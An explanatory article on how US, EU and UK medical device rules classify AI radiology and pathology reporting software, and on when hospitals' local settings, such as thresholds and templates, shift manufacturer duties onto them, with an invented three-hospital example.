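# Medical device rules for clinical AI and the validation of locally configured reporting systems

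## What is a locally configured reporting system, and how are medical devices regulated?

A diagnostic report is the document in which a radiologist or pathologist tells the treating doctor what an image or tissue sample shows. A reporting system is software that drafts, structures, completes or checks such a report for a clinician to sign. Hospitals seldom run this software exactly as delivered. They configure it by choosing a report layout, deciding how sensitive the software should be, writing instructions about wording, and connecting it to their own image archive and patient records.

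Much of this software is legally a medical device, so its maker needs evidence that it is safe and works before selling it. The maker gathers that evidence using particular versions and settings, but a hospital may be able to change some of those settings in an afternoon.

### From image to signature

A radiology report begins when a doctor, for example in an emergency department, orders a chest X-ray and gives a reason, such as sudden breathlessness. A radiographer takes the image and sends it to the hospital's image archive. The radiologist opens it beside any earlier images, dictates the findings and a short conclusion called the impression, corrects the text and signs the report. The signed report then goes into the patient record. Pathology works in much the same way, with a stained tissue slide in place of the X-ray.

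AI can enter this path early, when abnormalities are first detected. DeepHealth, a radiology software company, has a product that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared it for sale, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The product runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can support many products. Software of this kind can mark the image and leave the whole report to the radiologist.

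Some tools go further and draft the report. Aidoc's First Read analyses a chest X-ray and writes preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Aidoc wants it to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). A competing tool from Harrison.ai draws on the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and old reports (company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The company reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, which explains the interest from overstretched departments. Both tools hold a Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives them priority review at FDA but does not permit their sale. Harrison.ai says its tool is investigational and has not been cleared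 by FDA.

Other products work on the written report and leave the interpretation alone. The trade site AuntMinnie reported in June 2026 that Presto, from the company HOPPR, puts AI findings into a department's existing templates, which set the fixed sections, fields and wording that a report must follow. Software can also summarise, for instance by drafting an impression from findings that the radiologist has confirmed. It can check a finished draft for a left-right mix-up, an empty required field, or an impression that contradicts the findings.

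Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, describe a design that combines most of these functions. They work for Xylemed, a company in Dubai, and their paper contains no clinical results. They expect light regulatory scrutiny for template formatting, moderate to high scrutiny for software that suggests findings, and still higher scrutiny for a drafted impression. This ranking is the authors' own and regulators don't have to follow it, but the reasoning is sound because an error does more harm the closer the software comes to stating what is wrong with the patient. Jurisdictions use different tests to decide which functions legally count as a device.

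### What a hospital can configure

Kazemzadeh and Naderi treat local customisation as a requirement of good design. They argue for templates that a site can adjust, with a record of every version, because institutions differ in their preferred phrasing, required fields and wording of follow-up recommendations. They want the same control over prompts, terminology mappings and deployment settings. A hospital's choices fall into six layers.

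| Layer | What the site chooses | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Sections, required fields, default sentences | Headings and order affect appearance; required fields and default sentences affect clinical content |
| Active findings | Which detectable findings the software reports | Clinical content |
| Operating point | The score at which a finding counts as positive | Clinical content |
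| Prompt or style instructions | Length, tone, preferred phrases, ways of expressing doubt | Spelling and tone affect appearance; length and doubt can affect clinical content |
| Terminology mapping | The code or local term that stands for each finding | The text may look the same while the coded record changes meaning |
| Data links | Which earlier images, orders and history reach the software | Clinical content, wherever the software uses them |

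A detection model typically gives each possible finding a score, often between 0 and 1, and the software reports findings that score above a threshold, which sets the model's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. No threshold avoids both missed disease and false alarms unless the model separates sick from healthy patients perfectly, so someone has to decide which error matters more.

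Changes to templates and style instructions are often harmless, such as moving the impression to the top of the page. But many templates contain default sentences for normal findings, such as "No pleural effusion", which stay in the draft unless something replaces them. An instruction to "be concise" may lead the system to delete the phrase "a small pneumothorax cannot be excluded", so the referring doctor reads a more certain report than the image supports. Errors in terminology mapping are harder to notice, because the sentence that the radiologist checks remains correct while the wrong code goes to registries and follow-up systems.

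Data links affect a report's content by limiting the information the software can use. Software that never receives last week's image cannot report that a shadow has grown. Kazemzadeh and Naderi list failure modes that include comparison with the wrong earlier study and a mismatch between template and examination.

### One product at three hospitals

The product, hospitals and figures in this example are invented. A manufacturer sells a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports and can detect 20 findings. It tested the tool on adults, with detection of all 20 findings turned on, a threshold of 0.50, its own standard template and a working link to earlier images. Hospital A in the United States, Hospital B in the European Union and Hospital C in England install the same version.

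| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Emergency department | Outpatient clinic | Chest surgery centre |
| Pneumothorax per 1,000 X-rays | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Threshold for pneumothorax | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Active findings | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Template | Long, with a field for every finding | Short, with default normal sentences | Structured, with local codes |
| Link to earlier images | Yes | Yes | No |

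A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be an emergency. The software's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 96% and 90% at a threshold of 0.30, 90% and 95% at 0.50, and 80% and 99% at 0.70.

For every 1,000 X-rays, Hospital A's software then finds 48 of 50 cases and raises 95 false alarms. Hospital B's finds 8 of 10 with about 10 false alarms, and Hospital C's finds 90 of 100 with 45. About one in three flags is correct at Hospital A, compared with about two in three at Hospital C. The difference comes partly from the threshold and partly from how common the condition is. These figures hold only if sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold stay the same across patient groups, which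 is not guaranteed with real products.

If the model gives an X-ray a pneumothorax score of 0.60, Hospital A's draft reports a possible pneumothorax. Hospital B's threshold is higher, so its draft keeps the template's default sentence, "No pneumothorax". Hospital C's draft reports the finding but cannot show whether it is larger than yesterday, which a surgeon managing the patient's chest drain wants to know.

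Hospital B has a second problem, caused by two settings that were each reasonable alone. It switched off eight findings, including rib fractures, to reduce interruptions, but its template still prints "Bones: no abnormality". The draft therefore says the bones are normal even though the software no longer reports rib fractures.

### Device law in outline

Device law starts from a product's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states for it. US law calls this the "intended use". FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. Adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label gives a narrower indication within that use. A reporting system meant to arrange dictated text has a very different purpose from one meant to identify pneumothorax, even if their screens look alike.

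A product's purpose and its risk to patients determine its risk class, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. The manufacturer is the person or organization legally responsible for the device's design, evidence and safety. It must run a quality system, identify and reduce risks, support its claims with evidence, supply instructions for use and monitor the product after sale.

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. General controls, the baseline legal requirements, apply to all of them. Class II devices can also be subject to special controls written for their particular type. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, normally require premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most AI software uses an easier route, the 510(k). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines this as a procedure in which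 the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The legal term for this is "substantially equivalent".

A manufacturer can make a De Novo request when a device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that a successful request creates a new device type in class I or II, and that the device can then serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s. Either way, FDA judges the product described in the submission, so settings the submission doesn't mention have no supporting evidence.

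FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Of the total, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found only nine pathology devices among 1,430 authorised by the end of 2025.

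The total is approximate because FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also contains little about report drafting. Mesko found that, as of September 2026, no device on it used generative AI, the kind of model that writes text. The US law that will govern drafting tools is still being developed. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to ask how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

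In the European Union, no central agency approves most devices. The Medical Device Regulation covers radiology software, and a separate regulation for tests on samples taken from the body covers much pathology software. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that a device meets the legal requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this assessment is checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the Union.

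Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024) explain in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* that the legal requirements describe outcomes, not how to engineer a device to achieve them. Technical standards supply the detail on risk management, software development and usability. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows a standard harmonised with the legislation is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. Granlund and colleagues noted that in 2024 the device rules had no explicit requirements for AI.

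The United Kingdom has had its own regime since leaving the EU. Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are still based largely on older directives that the EU has since replaced. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these regulations. UK approved bodies do the work of notified bodies, and the UKCA mark replaces the CE mark, although Great Britain still accepts many CE-marked devices. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. Hospital C could therefore be using a product whose evidence only an EU notified body has examined.

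### Verification, validation and the gap between them

Manufacturers both verify and validate software, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Verification checks that the software meets its written specification, while validation checks that the product meets its users' needs and its intended purpose in real conditions of use. In the development process that Granlund and colleagues describe, verification includes code reviews and tests of the parts and of the whole system, and validation includes acceptance tests and clinical trial reports.

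Hospital B illustrates the difference between verification and validation. Suppose the specification requires the software to report a pneumothorax at any score of 0.70 or above. A tester who enters 0.69 and then 0.70, and sees the finding appear only the second time, has verified that function. Validating the tool would require the hospital's radiologists to use it on ordinary clinic patients while someone measured whether their signed reports still included the pneumothoraces and rib fractures. The sentence "Bones: no abnormality" would pass verification because the template prints exactly what its specification requires, but it could easily fail validation.

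No manufacturer can validate every configuration. If a site can switch 20 findings on or off separately, there are 2^20 combinations, just over a million, and threshold and template settings add more. The manufacturer has to test some of them and argue that the results hold for others. The validated range is the set of configurations for which it has shown that the product is safe and performs as claimed. A hospital may keep each setting within that range and still run an untested combination.

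Evidence gathered after sale seldom fills the gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from a planned start. Regulators therefore authorise a product that its manufacturer tested in some configurations, while the patient at Hospital B gets a report drafted at a threshold of 0.70 with eight findings switched off.

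## When does reporting software count as a medical device?

Reporting software is a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing disease, not simply because a hospital uses it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all start from this principle. All three regulate software that reads X-rays as a medical device, but not plain dictation software. They differ over software that rewrites or adds to a radiologist's words.

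### The four US conditions

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA (2026) explains how it reads that exclusion in guidance called *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. A software function falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

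1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

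Software that drafts a report from an image fails the condition on images. FDA counts X-ray, CT, ultrasound, MRI and pathology images as medical images. Marking or measuring a suspicious structure is analysis, and so is enhancing the picture. The software still fails if a radiologist corrects and signs the draft, because this condition concerns what goes into the software.

A radiologist's written report, by contrast, is medical information, and so is a summary of findings from a legally marketed detection product. A tool that only puts such findings into a department's template, as HOPPR's Presto is meant to do, could therefore fall outside device law, even though the detection product is still a device.

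Software can be a medical device even if it doesn't process images. One of FDA's examples is software that uses a radiologist's written findings on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The advice is specific and urgent, and the doctor has too little time to check its basis. Doctors will have this problem more often with reporting systems in emergency departments than with those in outpatient clinics.

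The condition on independent review also requires a good deal of disclosure. FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the required inputs, how it developed and tested the algorithm, and which of the patient's data are missing. In another of FDA's examples, software reads a patient's latest mammography report and lists follow-up options. The manufacturer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent, or which variables drove the advice. Manufacturers of many products built on language models would struggle to identify those variables.

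### A summary with a recommendation attached

FDA holds that software giving one specific diagnosis or instruction directs the professional's judgement rather than just supporting it, and so fails the condition on recommendations. The 2026 guidance keeps this reading, but FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets every other condition.

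One of the examples is software that takes a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for a radiology or pathology report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation drawn from clinical guidelines. A health professional then reviews, revises and finalises the text. FDA interprets the statute as making this function a device, but chooses not to enforce the device requirements for it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA has expanded its enforcement discretion without changing its interpretation of the statute. The law firm adds that many people think that interpretation went further than Congress intended. If they are right, the summary function was never a device, but manufacturers cannot count on a court agreeing.

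The distinction matters because FDA can end its discretion by revising the guidance, without a new law. A summary that makes no specific recommendation is less exposed to such a change, because FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that satisfy the condition on recommendations. If the summary also meets the other three conditions, it falls outside the definition of a medical device.

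Despite this exception, FDA still oversees software that also analyses the image to produce findings or measurements. It also oversees software whose recommendation relies on information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and consensus documents. A department's unpublished house rule on follow-up might not qualify. Covington also points out that FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This is a problem for radiology, where two follow-up intervals may both be defensible.

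The earlier version contained no such exception. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software failed the condition on recommendations if it gave a specific diagnostic output or follow-up directive, a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that FDA would have regulated the summary function under the 2022 text. He thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM [large language model] use cases" but expects little effect on traditional radiology AI, which analyses images.

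When FDA applies the condition on independent review, it still weighs the urgency of the decision and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust an automated suggestion too readily. Software that writes a summary meant to guide an urgent decision therefore remains a device. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that FDA removed both factors from its discussion of recommendations and concludes that more software can now escape device status, which makes the change sound larger than it is.

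### The EU test and Rule 11

EU law has no equivalent list of four conditions. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which includes diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment. National authorities give their shared interpretation of that definition in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The group revised the guidance in June 2025. *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025) found useful clarifications, including on AI, but no change of substance.

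Under the group's test, software that only stores, archives, transmits or looks up data is not a device. Other software is a device if it has a medical purpose and acts for the benefit of individual patients. The risk of harm does not affect this decision, but it does affect the risk class assigned later. Word processing and cosmetic changes to how data look do not make software a device, and speech-to-text systems are normally not devices either. Software that helps detect abnormalities on X-rays is a device, as is software that combines a patient's data with medical knowledge to recommend a diagnosis or treatment.

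A generated summary is harder to classify. Software that creates or modifies medical information can be a device if it does so for a medical purpose, and a drafted impression is arguably new information. A manufacturer could respond that its product only does clerical work. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* refers to continuing uncertainty about how the EU will treat products that summarise clinical conversations, and the same uncertainty applies to summaries of written findings.

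Once software counts as a medical device, Rule 11 of the Regulation usually sets its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Another part of the rule covers software that monitors physiological processes, and all other software is in class I. The Coordination Group reads the wording on diagnostic and treatment decisions broadly enough to cover nearly all medical device software, so very little of it falls in class I.

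The group puts image-analysis software for melanoma in class III because its purpose is to diagnose cancer. The same argument could apply to a chest X-ray tool that drafts findings of suspected lung cancer, and a patient could die if the tool missed a pneumothorax. The tool's manufacturer would have difficulty defending class IIa.

Much pathology software falls under a separate EU regulation, which has classes A to D and no Rule 11. The Coordination Group puts software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious in class C, the second highest.

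### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both regulations. A March 2026 briefing, *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026), listed the proposal as legislation in progress, with steps in the European Parliament still to come. The present Rule 11 applies until the regulations are amended, which requires Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council to agree on a text.

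Lawyers disagree about what the new Rule 11 would do. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reads it as making class I the general starting point for medical device software and calls this a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and says almost all such software is likely to stay in class IIa or above. The class matters because a manufacturer of class I software does not need a notified body to assess it.

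Much of the disagreement is about the words "serious" and "critical". According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), the proposal would allow software in class I but would put it in class IIa, IIb or III if it is intended for use in "serious" or "critical" situations. The firm thinks this leaves too much room for interpretation. A broad reading of "serious" would keep any software that drafts chest X-ray findings in the higher classes, because chest X-rays are used to look for cancer and collapsed lungs. Software that tidies or summarises a radiologist's text could benefit more from the change. Pathology software would not benefit, since Solicitors Journal notes that the Commission left the classification rules for in vitro diagnostics unchanged.

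### Summaries and AI scribes in the United Kingdom

The UK regulator has directly addressed generative summaries, at least for software that starts from speech. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, covers AI scribes, which turn spoken words into notes, letters and other text. A product is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a clinical conversation for the clinician to review. Nor is it one if it arranges what the clinician and patient said into structured fields, suggests codes for conditions they named aloud, or drafts a letter from the conversation and the patient's record. In each case, the product must add no new information meant to influence the clinical decision.

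Reporting software becomes a medical device when the manufacturer intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatment. One of MHRA's examples is close to radiology reporting, in which software drafts a report from a clinician's dictation and the patient's test results, then analyses them and proposes diagnoses. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer whose website or sales material implies otherwise.

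This position is looser than the National Health Service's (NHS) earlier one. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* describes earlier NHS England advice under which generative summarisation could itself make a scribe a device. Suppliers also needed a class I device registration to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*. The College objects to the new position, arguing that generating a summary involves judging what is important enough to include, and that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them.

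MHRA's examples support the point about marketing. A scribe that only summarises is not a device, but an identical scribe becomes one if it is advertised as guiding diagnosis. Any test based on intended purpose has this result, including, to some degree, the US and EU tests. The College's concern about omissions is harder to answer. MHRA expects manufacturers to design their products to avoid invented or unintended output, but such output does not by itself give a product a new intended purpose. Software that drops the words "a small pneumothorax cannot be excluded" from a summary could therefore mislead a surgeon and still fall outside device law.

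For products that are devices, Great Britain's older rules are often less strict than Rule 11. Software that allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis, is normally in class IIa and needs outside certification. Other diagnostic software can be in class I. EU rules apply in Northern Ireland, so a hospital in Belfast cannot rely on the MHRA's answer about summaries.

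### Five functions under three regimes

| Function | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Not a device | Normally not a device | Not a device |
| Filling a template with the clinician's own findings | Not a device if it only arranges them | Not a device if it only formats them | Not a device |
| Summary of written findings | Plain summary: not a device if it meets all four conditions. With one guideline-based recommendation: a device FDA does not police | Plain summary: unsettled. With a suggested diagnosis: a device | Plain summary: not a device. With a suggested diagnosis: a device |
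| Draft from the image | Device under FDA oversight | Device, class IIa or higher in radiology | Device, normally class IIa |
| Automatic follow-up advice | List of options: can be outside the definition. Single option: may fall under FDA's discretion. Urgent advice: device under oversight | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class I or IIa |

Some of these entries are inferences. FDA's guidance does not discuss dictation, but software that only transcribes speech has no diagnostic purpose. MHRA wrote its guidance for products that capture speech, so a British tool that works from typed findings or images falls under MHRA's general software rules, which use the same definition of a device.

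FDA, the EU and MHRA differ most on software that suggests follow-up. FDA accepts that software can read a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures and list possible next steps, such as repeat scans or a referral, without being a device. In the EU, software that makes a recommendation for an individual patient is decision support and therefore a device, however many options it lists. MHRA also treats a scribe that suggests follow-up options as a device, although software that only shows the clinician reference material may not be one.

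### One option can move a product across the line

Suppose a radiologist dictates "6 mm nodule, right upper lobe" into a reporting product. With its basic settings, the software writes an impression that repeats the finding in the hospital's preferred wording. An administrator turns on an "add follow-up" option, and the next draft recommends a CT scan in 6 to 12 months, citing a published guideline. Another option lets the software open the image and measure the nodule itself.

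In the United States, software with only the basic summary function can fall outside the device definition. Adding the follow-up option makes it a device, though FDA may choose not to enforce the device requirements. Adding the measuring option brings it under full oversight. In Great Britain, the software is regulated as a device once it gives follow-up advice. In the EU, it is unclear whether the basic summary function alone makes the software a device, but adding either option does.

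An optional feature can bring a product under the rules even when the feature is switched off. For example, MHRA treats an entire scribe as a device because the manufacturer offers and promotes an optional "generated insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and treatments, whether or not a particular doctor uses it. FDA looks at each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The EU's Coordination Group works by module and expects the manufacturer to tell users which modules carry the CE mark and to show that the whole combination is safe, including the parts with no medical purpose.

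Reporting software can also become a medical device without the hospital changing any settings, if the supplier adds a feature in an update. In their letter to NHS organisations, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to have a process for reviewing any change in function that may alter a product's legal status. They also want contracts that let hospitals manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

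### Where drafting from images stands

Software that drafts a report from the image is a device in all three jurisdictions, and its makers are still working towards authorisation. In the United States, Cognita CXR received a Breakthrough Device Designation in March 2026 and Aidoc's First Read received one in June. FDA grants this status to devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets priority review and earlier, more frequent discussions with FDA staff. At that point FDA has not found the device safe or effective, so the company must still use one of the ordinary US routes to market. The designation has no legal force in the EU, where either product would need a certificate from a notified body.

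Accounts conflict on whether FDA has authorised any generative device. Mesko found none on the agency's AI list in September 2026, but there are reports of a clearance under K253281, which denotes a 510(k) submission from 2025. The list is too incomplete to rule out such a clearance. The K253281 entry in FDA's 510(k) database is a more reliable source, and the intended use recorded there matters more than whether the device is called generative. For example, a clearance for software that rewords text would not authorise a product that drafts findings from an X-ray.

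The rules for these products may also change. FDA is consulting on generative AI through its August 2026 discussion paper, and RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that FDA and MHRA officials were still working in October on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

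## Which local settings change the device, and who then answers for it?

A hospital is using the device when it chooses among settings the manufacturer has validated. If it goes beyond them, it is modifying the device and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. EU and US law both support this distinction, but legislators did not have threshold sliders or prompt boxes in mind, so some everyday changes to a reporting system are hard to classify.

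### Where the validated range is set

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires a device to comply with its rules when "properly installed, maintained and used in accordance with its intended purpose". The manufacturer defines that purpose in its label, instructions for use, sales material and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer's technical documentation, the file of design and test records behind the product, must also describe the configurations it plans to sell. Notified bodies can examine that file, but hospitals rarely see it and have to work from the instructions for use.

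In the United States, changes are judged against the device that FDA most recently cleared, including its specifications and labelling. FDA publishes summaries of many 510(k) submissions, so a hospital can often read at least an outline of the evidence.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work out common approaches, is drafting advice on what manufacturers should tell users. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft of 7 April known as N93, lists which patients and conditions the device suits, which inputs it accepts, how well it performed in tests and what data those tests used. The list has no separate entry for the settings that a site may change.

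Instructions are often least precise where hospitals most need them. Suppose the manual for the invented chest X-ray tool tells administrators to "adjust the threshold to local needs" and gives no limits. A hospital can argue that the manufacturer offered every value the settings screen accepts, and the manufacturer can reply that it tested only 0.50. The hospital has the better argument if it used the ordinary settings screen, because the manufacturer built that control and could have restricted it. Its argument is much weaker if an engineer edited a configuration file. In either case, the hospital still lacks evidence that the tool works at other thresholds, so it needs the manufacturer to state in writing which values, combinations of settings and patient groups it tested.

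A device's owner, such as a hospital, may not get specifications from the manufacturer. While FDA was drafting its guidance on altered devices, a trade association of service companies complained that manufacturers had no duty to give them to owners (RAPS, 2024). FDA's final guidance recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers of reusable devices include key performance and safety specifications in the labelling.

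### When a European hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties

Article 16(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* applies to any "natural or legal person", including a hospital. A person takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they supply a device under their own name, change the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service, or modify such a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the law. The EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics contains the same rule, so the same question arises for pathology departments.

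The wording on modification covers a change that may affect compliance, even if nobody has shown that it made the device unsafe. An untested setting could qualify, because the manufacturer's claim of compliance depends on evidence gathered at other settings.

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group (2018), anyone covered by Article 16(1) must register as a manufacturer and apply for the appropriate conformity assessment. For software that drafts chest X-ray findings, that assessment involves a notified body. Few radiology departments could assemble the necessary file, since most of the design records belong to the original company. The article exempts someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose, but this exception does not cover a setting applied to a whole department. A separate exemption for in-house devices may relieve a hospital of some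 of these duties.

Official guidance gives little help in deciding whether a setting counts as a modification. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2021-26* (2021) answers questions about Article 16 but expressly leaves out the article's first paragraph. The group's guidance on significant changes, *MDCG 2020-3*, is for manufacturers whose products are still sold under certificates from the older directives. It counts a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a simple bug fix. These examples are a useful comparison for a hospital, although they address a different legal question.

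The rules are clearer when the manufacturer itself changes the product. It must decide whether the new release differs significantly from the version that was assessed and, if so, repeat the conformity assessment before selling it.

### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

American manufacturers apply a similar test. A new 510(k) is necessary when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or when it makes a major change to the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a sequence of questions. The manufacturer first sets aside changes that only strengthen cybersecurity or return the software to its cleared specification. For anything else, it asks:

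1. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control?
2. Does it add or alter a safeguard that is needed to prevent serious harm?
3. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the intended use?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it normally records its reasoning and proceeds without one. Even a change that improves the device can trigger a submission. The manufacturer must also compare each new version with the most recently cleared device rather than the previous update, which stops small changes from adding up to a large one that FDA never reviews.

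This rule fits a hospital badly because it covers a device that a person "currently has in commercial distribution or is reintroducing into commercial distribution". A hospital that alters its own copy and keeps it on its own servers is not obviously distributing anything. If the hospital has duties under US device law, they more likely come from the rules on remanufacturing.

### Whether remanufacturing includes a hospital's settings

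Remanufacturing means doing anything to a finished device that significantly changes its performance or safety specifications or its intended use. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) explains that a change is generally significant if it takes the device outside the original manufacturer's specifications, introduces new risks or significantly modifies existing ones. Anyone who remanufactures a device legally becomes a manufacturer and must register with FDA, list the device, report adverse events, run a quality system and obtain any authorisation the altered device needs before starting the work.

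FDA considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing. It lists some activities that probably are not, including installing the manufacturer's updates, returning to a previous configuration, managing user accounts and switching Wi-Fi on or off. The list does not include changing a detection threshold or a report template. The nearest entry covers work that the manufacturer has explicitly authorised and that keeps the device within its specifications. A setting the manufacturer offers and has specified fits that entry well, but one it has never specified does not.

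At a webinar recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2024), FDA policy analyst Katelyn Bittleman said that software changes the agency has not reviewed in a marketing submission are "most likely remanufacturing", and that the agency looks at the activity, largely regardless of who performs it. On that approach, a hospital could not avoid the rules by calling itself a mere user.

Other parts of the guidance support the opposite reading. FDA's definition of third-party servicers excludes healthcare organisations, and FDA addresses its section on remanufacturers' duties to original manufacturers and service companies. The guidance mainly concerns the repair and upgrading of reusable equipment, and the webinar's worked example was an endoscope with a replacement lens. A hospital that retrains a model or rewrites its code is doing something close to what FDA describes. It is much less certain that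 FDA would treat a radiology administrator who changes a value in a settings menu as a remanufacturer, even if no evidence supports that value.

### Cobbaert's scheme and the IMDRF draft

Legal categories built around repairs and new releases do not describe local AI changes very well. Cobbaert offers a more suitable scheme in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 chapter of a handbook on medical software regulation. The scheme first distinguishes global from local change. In global change, the manufacturer updates a central model, and every site's copy matches some version of it. In local change, the copies learn separately and become different from one another.

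Koen Cobbaert then asks who controls the change. In the simplest case, the model is locked and does not learn during use, but its user may still be able to change the operating point. In his example, the operator of tuberculosis screening software at an airport can change the operating point from the factory default. Other models learn continuously within limits the manufacturer has set, such as one that adjusts a Parkinson's patient's medication as the disease progresses.

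A manufacturer can also let a hospital retrain the model. Cobbaert describes a sepsis model at a hospital that begins recording two additional blood measurements. The manufacturer has already shown that these work as inputs and has written a protocol for adding them. The hospital follows the protocol to retrain its copy, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device.

His fourth scenario matters most for liability. In it, the user deliberately goes beyond the manufacturer's limits, ignores its protocol or builds the device into a new one. Even a narrower purpose can exceed the limits. In his example, software reads laboratory test curves for plants, animals and people, and someone trains it further until it is especially good at reading curves for the COVID-19 virus. That more specific claim requires a higher standard of performance, so he counts the change as significant.

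Cobbaert gives three possible outcomes when a user alters a device. A user who puts the altered device on the market becomes its manufacturer, and the original company becomes a supplier. An EU health institution that alters the device only for its own use becomes an in-house manufacturer. Anyone else is misusing the device and, in his view, falls outside device regulation. This last conclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 16(1), which covers any person who modifies a device already in service, whether or not they sell it. He also does not explain how the in-house rules and Article 16(1) interact when a hospital alters a product it has bought.

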